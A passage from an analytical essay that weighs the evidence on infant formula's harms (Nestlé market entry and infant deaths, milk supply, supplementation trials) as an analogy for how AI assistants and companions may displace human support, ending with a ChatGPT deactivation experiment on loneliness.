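Like the American sibling studies, this one compares brothers and sisters, typically born 29 months apart. Because Nestlé entered countries at different times, the simplest version of the method would sometimes compare countries it entered late with countries it had entered earlier, where deaths might still be rising because of formula. The researchers avoided this by fitting their model only to babies born without Nestlé in the market. They used it to predict the death rate the other babies would have had without Nestlé, then averaged the differences between the predicted and actual rates.

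They did this separately for households with clean water, such as piped water or a protected well, and those with unclean water, such as an open well, a river or a tanker.

| | Unclean water | Clean water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Births in the sample | 779,659 | 1,843,004 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Extra deaths per 1,000 after entry | 19.4 | 3.6 |
| 95% interval | 10.4 to 28.3 | −0.8 to 8.0 |
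| Extra deaths in the year of entry | 6.0 | −7.8 |
| One year later | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| Two years later | 14.8 | 10.1 |
| Three years later | 37.7 | 10.0 |
| Four years later | 25.7 | 0.8 |
| Five years later | 33.5 | 11.0 |

In homes with unclean water, the extra deaths amount to a 27% increase and build up over several years, as one would expect if formula spread gradually through a country. In homes with clean water, the average increase is small and could be zero. The researchers describe this as no effect, which is slightly too strong, because deaths in these homes were about 10 per 1,000 above the prediction in three of the six years, and chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large.

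### Dirty water or lost breast milk

Anttila-Hughes and colleagues conclude that the deaths came from mixing formula with unclean water and that the loss of breast milk mattered little. They reason that this loss is the same whether or not a home has clean water, so if it were deadly, deaths would have risen clearly in homes with clean water too.

The antibodies in breast milk may protect a baby more when there are more germs around, though the argument assumes that breast milk protects babies equally everywhere. *Mother's Milk and Sewage*, by Habicht, DaVanzo and Butz, compared breastfed babies in Malaysia with babies who weren't breastfed. In homes with neither piped water nor a toilet, the babies who weren't breastfed were five times as likely to die after the first week of life. In homes with a toilet, they were about two and a half times as likely. If breast milk does protect babies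 more where there are more germs, deaths would have risen most in homes with unclean water even if every bottle had been sterile.

*Infant feeding practices and diarrhoea in sub-Saharan African countries* reports the opposite pattern in survey data. Breastfeeding soon after birth was associated with 24% lower odds of diarrhoea in homes with improved sanitation, but only 16% lower odds in other homes. This study measured illness, whereas the Malaysian study counted deaths, and in both, mothers chose how to feed their babies. The evidence doesn't show how much of the harm came from unclean water and how much from the lack of breast milk.

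The remedy depends on why the babies died. Chlorine tablets in the packet or ready-mixed formula, both of which the researchers suggest, would have prevented deaths from dirty water but not deaths from a lack of antibodies.

### How far to trust the estimate

Nobody knows how many mothers switched to formula when Nestlé arrived, because the surveys recorded feeding only for a woman's youngest living child, who in these countries was born after Nestlé entered. The researchers instead used UNICEF figures from 1998 onward for 103 countries. Among babies aged two to three months, the share given formula or other milk alongside breast milk was 7.6 percentage points higher in countries where Nestlé sold formula. The share given such milk without breast milk was 2.1 points higher, though that difference could be due to chance.

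Together these make about 10 babies in 100. If Nestlé's entry changed the feeding of only that many, the same division as in Belarus gives

19.4 per 1,000 ÷ 0.097 = 200 per 1,000

so one in five of the babies who switched would have died because of it. That is very hard to believe, especially as most of them were still getting some breast milk. The UNICEF figures compare countries at a single point in time and don't show what entry did, least of all in homes with unclean water. If 40 babies in 100 switched, the figure falls to about 50 per 1,000, which is easier to credit. So either entry changed feeding far more than the comparison between countries suggests, or 19.4 is too high.

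In their own plausibility check, the researchers estimated 15 to 28 extra deaths per 1,000. They assumed that Nestlé's formula reached 14% to 25% of babies, and that formula multiplies a baby's risk of dying from diarrhoea by 10.5 compared with exclusive breastfeeding. Without formula, many of these babies would have had water or gruel as well as breast milk, so the check probably overstates how many deaths formula added.

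The surveys also recorded a household's water source only at the time of the interview, and the researchers applied it to all earlier births, so some homes in the clean-water group must have had dirty water when their children were small. From countries with two surveys, they estimated that about 0.4% of households a year switched from unclean to clean water. Correcting for this lowers the clean-water result from 3.6 to 2.9.

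Nestlé chose its markets deliberately, going first to countries with more people and higher incomes, reasons it gave in its annual reports. Infant mortality and birth rates did not predict where it went next, which is reassuring. Some other change at the time of Nestlé's entry could still have harmed only families with unclean water. A government might, for example, have opened its markets while cutting rural clinics. In the three years before entry, deaths in the two groups of countries moved together, but the margins of error are wide enough to hide a drift of several deaths per 1,000.

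There has been little published criticism of the study. In *A 40-Year Controversy*, written for the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, Dinerstein (2018) objected that the study had no data on which mothers used formula or whether they treated the water first. This weakens the claim that contaminated formula was the cause. It doesn't undermine the estimate of what followed Nestlé's entry, which, like the comparison of Belarusian hospitals, doesn't depend on knowing what each mother did.

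### Why the estimate doubled

Dinerstein was responding to the first version of the study, in which Anttila-Hughes and colleagues reported a much smaller rise in deaths.

| | 2018 version | 2025 revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | 2.48 million births, 46 countries | 2.62 million births, 38 countries |
| Meaning of unclean water | Surface water, such as rivers | Also open wells and springs, tankers and carts |
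| Main comparison | Babies in the same region | Siblings |
| Extra deaths per 1,000, unclean water | 9.4 (3.6 to 15.6) | 19.4 (10.4 to 28.3) |
| Implied deaths in 1981 | About 66,000 | About 212,000 |

The broader definition of unclean water should, if anything, have lowered the estimate, since surface water is the dirtiest source. The switch to comparing siblings doesn't explain the increase either. The 2018 version included a sibling comparison as a check, and its result, calculated the same way as the 9.4, is only about 5.4.

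That leaves the new statistical method, the choice of countries and the weights. Eleven of the 20 comparison countries were not in the first version. The revision also gives every country equal weight, so 1,619 births in Cambodia count for as much as 91,543 in Egypt. Anttila-Hughes and colleagues don't say how much each change contributed. The newer method handles staggered entry better, which is a reason to prefer the revision, but a result that doubles with such choices needs a wider margin of error than the reported one. A rise of 11 to 15 deaths per 1,000 fits both versions, as well as the revision's estimate of 12.4 for countries that Nestlé entered after 1984.

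The figure for 1981 comes from multiplying the 53.8 million births that year in poorer countries where Nestlé sold formula by the share of households with unclean water, which works out at about 20%, and by 19.4 per 1,000. But the 19.4 is based on 18 countries, and Nestlé entered 12 of them after 1981. The researchers' total of 10.9 million deaths between 1960 and 2015 is even less certain, because it assumes that an effect measured over the first five years continued for decades.

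### The larger death tolls

Campaigners and health agencies have given much higher numbers. Derrick Jelliffe, a specialist in child health at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the US Senate that formula caused 10 million infant deaths a year, which would have been nearly all infant deaths in the world at the time. In the early 1980s officials at UNICEF and the American aid agency suggested up to a million. The World Health Organization estimated 1.4 million in 2009, and a 2016 paper in *The Lancet* about 820,000.

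Unlike the Nestlé study, the two later figures estimate how many lives near-universal breastfeeding would save, so they include babies who get water, gruel or animal milk as well as those on any company's formula. Modellers take the relative risk of death for babies fed in different ways and calculate how many deaths recommended feeding would prevent.

The relative risks are the weak point. Rethink Priorities' *Beyond all or nothing* examines a pooled analysis in which babies who had no breast milk were 14.4 times as likely to die as exclusively breastfed babies. The analysis used only three studies, all observational, so selection could have inflated the ratio.

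In *Breastfeeding Promotion Programs* (2023), the charity evaluator GiveWell found no high-quality evidence from poorer countries on how promoting breastfeeding affects deaths. It therefore combined trials suggesting that promotion cuts diarrhoea by about 16% with trials of water treatment, which show how far deaths fall when diarrhoea does. GiveWell estimated that promotion reduces deaths among babies older than a month by about 7%. The calculation assumes that breast milk saves lives in much the same way as clean water, which is close to what the Nestlé study set out to test. The advantage of the Nestlé estimates over all of these is that they come from observed changes in deaths, although those changes have more than one possible explanation.

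### Why an average misleads

Whichever version is nearer the truth, formula did much more harm in some homes than in others. A *harm condition* is a feature of the setting that determines whether a substitute does harm, such as unclean water in this case. The average effect across a population depends on how common the condition is:

average effect = (share with the condition × effect on them) + (share without it × effect on them)

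In the 2018 version, the 15.4% of households that used surface water had 9.4 more deaths per 1,000. The rest had 3.5 fewer, though that difference could be due to chance. The weighted average is 0.154 × 9.4 − 0.846 × 3.5, or about −1.5, which is close to what the researchers found for the whole population. Someone who saw only that average would conclude that formula did no harm.

The average effect also varies between countries, even if formula has the same effect on the same kind of household everywhere. With the 2025 estimates, Egypt, where 1.6% of households had unclean water, would have about 4 extra deaths per 1,000. The Democratic Republic of Congo, where 54% did, would have about 12. PROBIT was run in a country with good sanitation, so a mother who relies on a river can't use its results to judge whether formula is safe.

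Clean water may not be enough to make formula safe. ENN's *Effect of Breastfeeding and Formula Feeding on Transmission of HIV-1* describes a trial in Nairobi among mothers with HIV, who can pass the virus to their babies through breast milk. Only women with access to treated city water could take part. The researchers also gave the formula group free formula, showed them how to prepare it, and told them to boil the water and feed the baby from a cup. A mother with clean water but too little money might use too little powder to make it last, and one without instructions might mix it wrongly. Breast milk was also dangerous for the babies in this trial, so the harm a substitute does depends partly on how safe the thing it replaces is.

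### What might play the part of clean water for AI

Clean water makes infant formula safer, but which conditions make chatbots safer is still guesswork. Four are worth testing: the user's friendships, what the user already knows, whether the user can reach a professional, and how the product works.

If AI companions do harm mainly by displacing company, they should do more damage to people who start out with more friends, because those people have more company to lose. If the harm comes mainly from what the chatbot tells people, isolated users should fare worse, because friends can notice when someone is acting on bad advice and talk them out of it. The first possibility parallels the explanation of the Nestlé deaths by lost breast milk, and the second parallels the explanation by contaminated formula. Researchers could test these predictions by counting each person's friends, assigning access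 to a companion by lottery, and checking whether the harm grows or shrinks with the number of friends. Some companion studies already report results by size of social network.

Wrong answers from a chatbot should lead to fewer bad decisions among people who already know the subject. Suppose a beginner gains 10 points from a right answer and loses 30 from a wrong one because she acts on it. Asking the chatbot helps her on average only if it is wrong less than 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 25% of the time. A specialist who spots most mistakes might gain 3 points from a right answer and lose 2 from a wrong one, so asking would help her on average at any error rate below 60%. Researchers could test this hypothesis by measuring participants' knowledge, planting errors in the answers some of them get, and correcting the errors afterwards. If specialists trust the chatbot as readily as beginners do, the hypothesis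 is wrong. For formula, the Nestlé data are only weak evidence on the comparable question of whether mothers' schooling reduces the harm. In homes with unclean water, the rise in infant deaths was 19.2 per 1,000 among mothers with at most primary schooling and 10.0 among the rest, but the second group was too small for a reliable comparison.

A chatbot could displace a clinician who is within reach, but that clinician could also catch its mistakes. If a person with a worrying symptom could see a doctor that week, a reassuring answer from a chatbot may delay her treatment. If the nearest clinic is a day's travel away, the chatbot may persuade her to go. Chatbot access should therefore lengthen the time to treatment for people who can easily see a doctor and shorten it for people who can't. A trial could test this by recording travel and waiting times before randomly assigning chatbot access.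 If the chatbot changes the time to treatment by the same amount in both groups, access to a doctor doesn't determine whether it does harm.

Product design differs from the other three because the maker controls it, as a formula company controls whether it sells powder or ready-mixed milk. Researchers could test its effect by randomly assigning people one of two versions of the same companion, one built to prolong conversations and the other to end them and suggest ringing a friend. If design matters, the first version should have the higher displacement ratio. If the second version works like ready-mixed formula, it should also narrow the gap in harm between vulnerable and other users. Researchers have made a similar comparison between tutoring software with and without guardrails.

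Anyone who tests enough conditions will find one that seems to matter by chance. Critics of formula were warning about dirty water in the 1970s, long before anyone had the data to check, which makes the Nestlé result more convincing than a pattern noticed afterwards. Studies of chatbots should likewise name the condition and the direction of its effect in advance, and measure the condition before people start using the product. Formula doesn't dirty a family's well, so it mattered little that the Nestlé study recorded water quality years late. But a companion might change how many friends its user has, and if a study counts them only at the end, researchers could mistake an effect of the companion for a condition that was there from the start.

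## Whether a source weakens when it is used less

The argument's second premise is that a mother ends up with less milk because her baby takes less of it, and that her supply stays lower after bottle-feeding stops. This is a loss to the mother, whereas the deaths that followed Nestlé's entry into poorer countries were harms to babies.

### How supply follows demand

For the first few days after birth, a mother makes only small amounts of colostrum, a thick early milk. *Fatal Hypernatremic Dehydration in a Term Exclusively Breastfed Newborn* (Del Castillo-Hegyi, Achilles and colleagues, 2022) cites average volumes of 56 millilitres (ml) on the first day, 185 on the second, 383 on the third and 580 on the fourth. Hormonal changes after the birth cause this increase. From then on, production depends mostly on how much milk leaves the breast.

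*Breastfeeding Interruption and Resumption* (Petroaie, Carauleanu and colleagues, 2026) reviews direct measurements of how milk production responds to milk removal. Babies took an average of 76% of the milk available. Breasts made less milk after gaps of 6 to 18 hours than after gaps of under 6 hours. In 6 of 13 breasts, production also sped up when the baby had emptied the breast more completely. The other seven showed no such link, so production follows milk removal less closely from one feed to the next than textbook accounts suggest.

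Something in the milk itself seems to slow production. Researchers have isolated a protein from goat's milk that slows the cells that secrete milk, and the cells recover once the milk is gone. Most of the work on this protein used animals, though production in women follows the same pattern. *Overabundant milk supply* gives another explanation, that a full breast responds less to prolactin, the hormone that drives milk production. Either way, each breast adjusts separately, so one can slow down while the other continues as before. When a mother has too much milk, doctors use this by having her empty both breasts and then feed from one side for several hours, so that the other fills up and slows down.

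Replacing a breastfeed with a bottle can create a need for more bottles. Suppose a baby takes 800 ml a day in eight feeds, and the parents replace the late-evening feed with a 100 ml bottle so that the mother can sleep. Her breasts stay full for twice as long each night, and her supply may fall to nearer 700 ml a day over the next week or so. If the parents then drop the bottle, the baby goes hungry. They conclude that the mother doesn't have enough milk and bring the bottle back, perhaps with a second one. The cycle can start without any real shortage. According to *Changes in R0/R∞ ratio and membrane capacitance are associated with milk removal*, the most common reason for giving extra feeds is a mother's belief that her milk supply is low, and the extra feeds then reduce her supply.

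The cycle depends on formula replacing breast milk the baby would otherwise have drunk. A baby who nurses fully and then drinks a little formula removes as much milk as one who only nurses, unless the formula makes the next feed smaller. Formula could even help supply if a newborn is so underfed that it is too weak to suck well. From the biology we can predict that replacing feeds will lower supply, but not what a small top-up will do.

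### What follows a bottle in hospital

An estimated 40 to 60% of full-term babies in Canada and the United States have at least one bottle of formula in their first week, according to *The role of antibiotic exposure and the effects of breastmilk*. *Impact of prelacteal feeds and neonatal introduction of breast milk substitutes* (Pérez-Escamilla, Hromi-Fiedler and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 48 studies that followed mothers over time. Mothers whose babies had anything other than breast milk in the first three days were 1.44 times as likely to stop exclusive breastfeeding before six months, and 2.23 times as likely to stop breastfeeding altogether. In one English study, babies who had formula in hospital breastfed for a median of 17 weeks, compared with 27 weeks for the others.

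Forty of the 48 studies only observed what mothers did, and low supply is a reason to give formula. Del Castillo-Hegyi and colleagues cite estimates that milk comes in late for 22% of healthy mothers, and that about 15% of first-time mothers who want to breastfeed exclusively still have too little milk in the first month despite intensive help. These mothers would give more formula and stop breastfeeding sooner even if formula had no effect on supply. Adjusting for income and schooling, as many of the studies did, doesn't remove this selection effect.

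One of the largest studies in the review covered 5,310 mothers in WIC, the American food programme for low-income families. In the first month, mothers whose babies were given formula in hospital stopped breastfeeding at about four times the rate of the others. After six months, they stopped at more than 14 times the rate. Existing differences between the mothers explain this pattern better than reduced milk supply does. A few bottles at birth should reduce supply mostly early on, whereas differences in plans, jobs and support can keep affecting breastfeeding for a year.

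A small trial best illustrates the problem, because it gives opposite answers depending on how the babies are grouped. In *Effect of early limited formula on duration and exclusivity of breastfeeding* (2013), Valerie Flaherman, a paediatrician at the University of California, San Francisco, and her colleagues randomly assigned 40 newborns to have small amounts of formula or none. At three months, 15 of 19 babies in the formula group (79%) were breastfeeding exclusively, against 8 of 19 (42%) in the other group. But the review by Pérez-Escamilla and colleagues compares the babies by whether they were having formula at one week, instead of by the groups they were assigned to. Grouped that way, 18% of the formula users were breastfeeding exclusively at three months, against 81% of the rest.

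The review does the same with an older Canadian trial of 621 mothers, in which hospital staff tried to limit formula. Michael Kramer, who later led the Belarus trial, was one of the researchers. The review lists the trial as evidence against formula because mothers who were still breastfeeding at nine weeks were less likely to have used it in hospital. However, the policy of restricting formula did not make mothers breastfeed for longer. The pooled figures include neither trial, but both show how much a comparison of users with non-users can differ from the result of an experiment.

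### Ten millilitres after each feed

In Flaherman's first trial, babies in the formula group got 10 ml after each breastfeed until their mother's milk came in. At eight to twelve feeds a day that is 80 to 120 ml, which is a lot compared with an average supply of 185 ml on the second day. All the babies had lost at least 5% of their birth weight. The difference between 79% and 42% is promising but fragile, because each group had only 19 babies at the end.

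In *Limited Amount of Formula May Facilitate Breastfeeding*, Straňák, Feyereislova and colleagues (2016) repeated the design in Prague with 104 newborns and analysed the results for 100. Nurses gave the formula by syringe so that the babies wouldn't get used to a bottle. Breastfeeding was somewhat more common in the formula group at three and six months, but chance could explain the differences. One baby in the formula group lost 10% or more of its birth weight, compared with ten in the other group.

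The Prague trial is weaker evidence about formula than it appears, because 39 of the 50 babies in the comparison group also had supplements. Most of these had donated breast milk, and only eight had formula. The trial therefore compared a small, fixed dose of formula with supplements given on request, and could not detect any harm common to both. Formula did seem to replace a little breastfeeding, as mothers in the formula group put their babies to the breast about 8.2 times a day, against 8.9 in the comparison group. If the missing feeds weakened milk supply, the effect was too small to detect three months later.

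Flaherman's team then ran a larger trial with 164 newborns at two American hospitals, using the same 10 ml doses. *The Effect of Early Limited Formula on Breastfeeding, Readmission, and Intestinal Microbiota* (Flaherman, Narayan and colleagues, 2018) covers the first month, and *Effect of Early Limited Formula on Breastfeeding Duration in the First Year* (Flaherman, Cabana and colleagues) covers the rest.

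| Trial | What the researchers counted | Formula group | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 40 babies | Exclusive breastfeeding at 3 months | 79% | 42% |
| Prague, 104 babies | Exclusive breastfeeding at 3 months | 84% | 68% |
| Prague, 104 babies | Any breastfeeding at 6 months | 80% | 68% |
| United States, 164 babies | Any breastfeeding at 1 month | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| United States, 164 babies | Any breastfeeding at 6 months | 65% | 77% |
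| United States, 164 babies | Any breastfeeding at 12 months | 29.6% | 48.1% |

Del Castillo-Hegyi and colleagues cite five randomised trials of small supplements and write that none found less breastfeeding at three months. Some of these reviewers belong to the Fed Is Best Foundation, an American advocacy group that warns parents about underfeeding in breastfed newborns. They count the 2018 and 2019 reports as two studies, but both concern the same 164 babies. They also call the fall in breastfeeding at one year "minimal", but the rate was 18 percentage points lower in the formula group than in the comparison group (95% interval 3 to 34), a relative drop of more than a third.

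Flaherman and colleagues have a better point about the cause, because the two groups differed from the start. By chance, the mothers in the formula group had planned to breastfeed for 8.6 months on average, against 9.9 months in the comparison group, and fewer of them were married. After adjusting for both, Flaherman and colleagues no longer found a clear difference. But they report a hazard ratio of 0.74 for stopping breastfeeding in the formula group, which literally means that these mothers stopped more slowly than the others. Adjusting for two modest imbalances is unlikely to have reversed such a large gap, so the ratio is probably inverted. If so, mothers in the formula group stopped about 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35), with a confidence interval from 12% slower to about twice as fast.

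Eglash (2019), a doctor who specialises in breastfeeding, argues in *Early Postpartum Formula Supplementation and Breastfeeding Rates at 6-12 months* that this trial refutes the favourable result of 2013. She also notes that two of its authors were paid consultants to formula makers, though that interest is unlikely to have pushed them towards a result that looks bad for formula. "Refutes" is too strong for an estimate this uncertain. The gap between the groups grew from 3 points at one month to 12 at six months and 18 at twelve months. If formula had reduced milk supply in the first week, the gap should have shown up sooner. But a few syringes of formula in hospital may also have made formula seem normal to some mothers, an effect that could take months to appear.

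A fourth trial, also involving Flaherman, enrolled 324 small newborns in Guinea-Bissau and Uganda. Ginsburg, de Sa and colleagues (2022) describe the plan in *Randomized controlled trial of early, small-volume formula supplementation among newborns*. Half the mothers got a sealed 59 ml bottle of formula to offer once a day, straight after a breastfeed, for 30 days. The formula was ready-mixed, which avoided the problem of unclean water. Berthold (2023), in *Should Formula Ever Be Used with Breastfeeding to Help Infants Thrive?*, reports that breastfeeding practices stayed the same in both groups, and that the formula babies had no more illnesses than the others and grew no faster. The formula babies drank about 32 ml of it a day, roughly 8% of the 390 ml or so that a 2.4 kg baby needs. Some of it probably replaced water or other foods rather than breast milk, since 12% of the formula group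 had these in the first month, against 21% of the other group.

The kind of supplement may matter as much as the amount. Cochrane's *Early additional food and fluids for healthy breastfed full-term infants* (2016) reviewed 11 trials. Babies given extra formula were slightly more likely to be breastfeeding at three months, but in a trial of 170 babies, those given sugar water were about a third less likely to be breastfeeding at twelve weeks. Sugar water may fill a baby's stomach without giving it the energy to nurse well. Cochrane rates all of this evidence as low quality.

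These trials tested small doses of formula given after a breastfeed, for days or weeks. No one has randomly assigned healthy mothers to replace half their feeds for three months, and no ethics committee would allow it. The closest evidence is from the Belarus trial, in which more mothers were still breastfeeding at twelve months where hospitals had stopped routinely giving newborns water and formula. That result fits the supply theory, but the programme also changed what staff told mothers, so we can't tell whether the difference came from milk supply or from the advice.

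### Getting the milk back

A loss of supply that is easy to undo would hardly count as weakening the source. In pigs, each mammary gland serves one piglet. If the piglet dies, its gland starts to shut down within about a day, and after 40 to 60 hours suckling can no longer restart it, according to *Amino acids and mammary gland development*. But the gland regrows in the next pregnancy and produces milk again if a piglet suckles.

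Women can restart milk production after a break, which is called relactation. *Interventions to support the re-establishment of breastfeeding* pools results from programmes that supported 2,478 mothers who were trying to do this. About 80% produced milk again, and 48.5% reached exclusive breastfeeding. One mother started relactation 14 weeks after the birth, when her baby was in hospital with severe dehydration. She had a few drops of milk by the sixth day and later breastfed exclusively. In another programme, which offered clinic visits and phone support to 200 healthy mothers, only 10% managed even mixed feeding.

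These programmes mostly reached mothers with a strong reason to try. In an online survey of 392 women described by Petroaie and colleagues, 34.9% had interrupted breastfeeding, and 39.4% of those had managed to resume. Support seems to help. In *Effectiveness of Relactation Supportive Program in Sustaining Exclusive Breastfeeding*, 75% of babies whose mothers had structured support were breastfeeding exclusively at six months, compared with 35.7% of those whose mothers had only routine counselling. That study was observational, so the supported mothers may have been more motivated to begin with. On this evidence, a mother can often recover her milk, but it takes a week or two of work and many don't succeed.

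### When a whole country stops

A fall in breastfeeding across a country could do harm that wouldn't show up in any one mother's body. Women who have never seen anyone nurse have fewer people to ask, and hospital staff may forget how to help. There are signs of gaps in professional knowledge today. In a Greek study described by Petroaie and colleagues, 57 mothers stopped breastfeeding because of a medicine, and 68.4% of them did so on professional advice that the investigators considered wrong. But nobody measured what professionals knew before formula, so these figures don't show that formula caused the gaps.

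The American record suggests that this kind of loss can be reversed, though slowly. In the early 1970s only about a quarter of American mothers breastfed. By 2011, according to official figures cited by Straňák and colleagues, 79% started and 49% were still breastfeeding at six months. Many of these mothers had drunk formula as babies, and their own mothers could have taught them little about nursing, but they were as able to make milk as their great-grandmothers had been. The recovery took about forty years and is still partial, since only about one American baby in four is exclusively breastfed for six months. Know-how can return much faster when an institution sets out to restore it, as in Belarus, where exclusive breastfeeding rose sharply once hospitals had retrained their staff.

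Wet nursing has not recovered as a trade since formula replaced it. Banks of donated, pasteurised milk now do part of that work in the United States, but few poor countries have them. In focus groups before the trial in Guinea-Bissau and Uganda, people said that mothers should not share breast milk.

In February 2022 Abbott, one of the largest formula producers in the United States, recalled several products and closed a plant in Michigan after finding bacterial contamination. *Race, Breastfeeding Support, and the U.S. Infant Formula Shortage* reports that out-of-stock rates for formula rose by more than 70%. If formula's displacement of breastfeeding were easy to reverse, breastfeeding should have risen during the shortage.

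Breastfeeding seems to have risen among new mothers during the formula shortage. *Triple Threat or Mere Inconvenience?* (2026) cites records from a rural children's clinic showing that more babies were breastfeeding at birth, one month and two months during the shortage than before it. The comparison has no control group, and one clinic is weak evidence about the whole country. Parents who already relied on formula mostly looked for other formula. *Cross-Sectional Analysis of Infant Diet, Outcomes, Consumer Behavior and Parental Perspectives* (Damian-Medina, Cernioglo and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 178 parents whose babies were about ten weeks old at the time. It found that 81% had switched formulas, 29% had visited four or more shops within a day, and 26% had travelled more than 20 miles. The survey was online and relied on memory, so it may over-represent families who struggled.

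The two findings are compatible. A woman who gave birth during the shortage could choose to breastfeed, and her body was ready to make milk. A woman who had stopped nursing two months earlier would have had to relactate with a hungry baby while formula ran out. The shortage therefore shows that a population can return to the natural input through newcomers, even if few of those who have already switched go back.

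### A small model of capacity

The same pattern can be written as a rule for any source whose strength depends on practice. Let capacity be how much the source can supply and use be how much people draw on it, with both equal to 1 at the start:

next period's capacity = 0.8 × today's capacity + 0.2 × today's use

The numbers 0.8 and 0.2 are only illustrative. With them, most of a source's strength carries over, and the rest depends on how much people use it now.

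Suppose a substitute arrives and use of the source drops to 0.8. If the user goes on drawing that fixed amount, capacity falls to 0.96, then 0.928, and levels off at 0.8, where the source is weaker but can still meet the demand on it. If the user instead always draws 80% of whatever the source can currently give, capacity becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its previous value every period, so it shrinks by 4% each time and never levels off.

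| Periods after the substitute arrives | Capacity if use stays at 0.8 | Capacity if use is always 80% of capacity | Substitute needed in the shrinking case, to meet a need of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

The two cases look almost the same at first, so a study that ended after five periods would have trouble telling a source that was stabilizing from one that was declining to zero. A mother who replaces the same evening feed every day is in the stable case. Parents who add formula whenever the baby seems hungry, which happens more often as the milk declines, are in the shrinking case.

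The model also explains why the small trials found so little. If use drops to 0.9 for two periods and then recovers, capacity falls only to 0.964, and if the baby empties the breast before getting formula, use doesn't drop at all. Recovery requires use to exceed what the source can currently supply. If capacity has fallen to 0.8 and people draw exactly 0.8, it stays there. A mother who relactates raises use above supply by putting the baby to a nearly dry breast, or pumping, many times a day. Restoring a lapsed friendship may likewise take more calls than the friendship seems to justify at the time.

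Most mothers feed one baby at a time, so when that baby takes less milk, use falls by the same amount. A teacher may have thirty pupils. If they all ask equally often and three start taking all their questions to a chatbot, the teacher gets 10% fewer questions, and the other pupils may make up the difference by asking more. Use falls much further if the whole class switches. Whether people weaken as sources therefore depends more on how many of their users rely on AI than on how heavily any one user does. An overworked source may benefit from less use, as a mother with too much milk does when she feeds less from one side.

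### Four ways a person can become a weaker source

Loss of skill is the closest parallel to a falling milk supply. A doctor who stops reading scans may get worse at it, just as a breast makes less milk when it isn't emptied. But milk production responds within hours or days, while professional skill probably takes months or years to fade. Recovery also differs, because a new pregnancy rebuilds the gland without any teaching, while a skill that a whole profession has dropped survives only if someone can still teach it.

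People can also become less willing to help. A friend who hears from someone only after the chatbot has failed may stop answering. Similarly, mothers who worry about their supply often stop breastfeeding even though they have enough milk. If the twelve-month gap in Flaherman's trial was real, a change in mothers' willingness to breastfeed explains it better than a loss of milk. Measuring only a source's ability to help would miss a loss of willingness.

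Lower demand can leave a community with fewer people offering help, even if those who remain are as good as ever. The parallel in infant feeding is the disappearance of wet nurses, rather than any change within one mother. When families stopped paying for wet nursing, women had little reason to offer it. Volunteers who run a helpline, or a retired neighbour who explains tax forms, could likewise stop offering help if nobody asked. The American recovery in breastfeeding is a poor guide to whether such helpers would return, because every birth creates a new potential source of milk.

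Finally, users may forget how to ask other people for support. Petroaie and colleagues report that even short interruptions can lead a baby to refuse the breast, and the Prague nurses used syringes because they feared that a bottle would teach the baby a different way of sucking. If the baby refuses, the mother may have plenty of milk at first, but her supply dwindles because the milk stays in the breast. Similarly, an adult who has spent a year with a companion that never needs an explanation or a favour in return could find it hard to turn to a friend who is still glad to listen. Losing the habit of asking would affect all of the adult's friendships, while a baby's refusal affects only one mother, for a few months at most.

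## AI companions, everyday assistants and time with other people

The best evidence on whether chatbots reduce the time people spend with each other comes from a *deactivation experiment*, which randomly assigns existing users to stop using a product for a time. Between May and July 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 of them to stop for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day.

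Everyone in the trial had used ChatGPT for at least a month and for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The results therefore apply mainly to AI assistants rather than companions.

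### A fortnight without AI

The table shows how much the 14-day group changed compared with the one-day group. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if giving up AI had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference, in SD | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
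| People interacted with, from daily reports | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05 | 0.576 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial ended | −0.16 | 0.016 |

A 0.10 SD drop in loneliness is small. If loneliness follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who gave up AI for two weeks will be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 53% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found no clear effect on mood or general well-being.

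The paper's abstract reports a significant increase in the time people spent socialising. The average difference over the two weeks, 0.13 SD, was not significant, but the difference grew significantly, by about 0.024 SD a day. Together, these figures imply a gap of about zero at the start and roughly 0.3 SD at the end. People may need several days to start spending their free time with other people, in which case the later figure is the better guide. But participants were also dropping out as the trial went on, and more of them left the one-day group.

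At the end, people in the 14-day group described in writing how their social lives had changed. About 42% described better interactions, another 42% little or no change, and 9% worse or mixed interactions. Only 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe or brainstorming with a colleague, while 18.8% described seeking more interaction in general and 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. The 7.7% may be too low, because few people would remember a two-minute question to a colleague when asked about their social life.

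When people stopped using AI, their loneliness fell by about the same amount however much time they had been spending with it each day. If chatbots displaced company minute for minute, the heaviest users should have gained most. Loneliness did, however, fall further among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Displacement may build up as habits settle, but early adopters probably differ from later ones in other ways too.

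The participants knew which group they were in and reported almost all the outcomes themselves. Those who gave up AI for two weeks and reported every day how many people they met could easily have guessed what the researchers expected. The lack of change in mood and general well-being is some reassurance, because people trying to please the researchers would probably have reported improvements there too.

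The 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group $5.71, which may be why 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey but only 74% of the one-day group did. If the people who left the one-day group were busier and more sociable than those who stayed, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of giving up AI. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for dropout and got similar estimates, but they could adjust only for characteristics they had measured.

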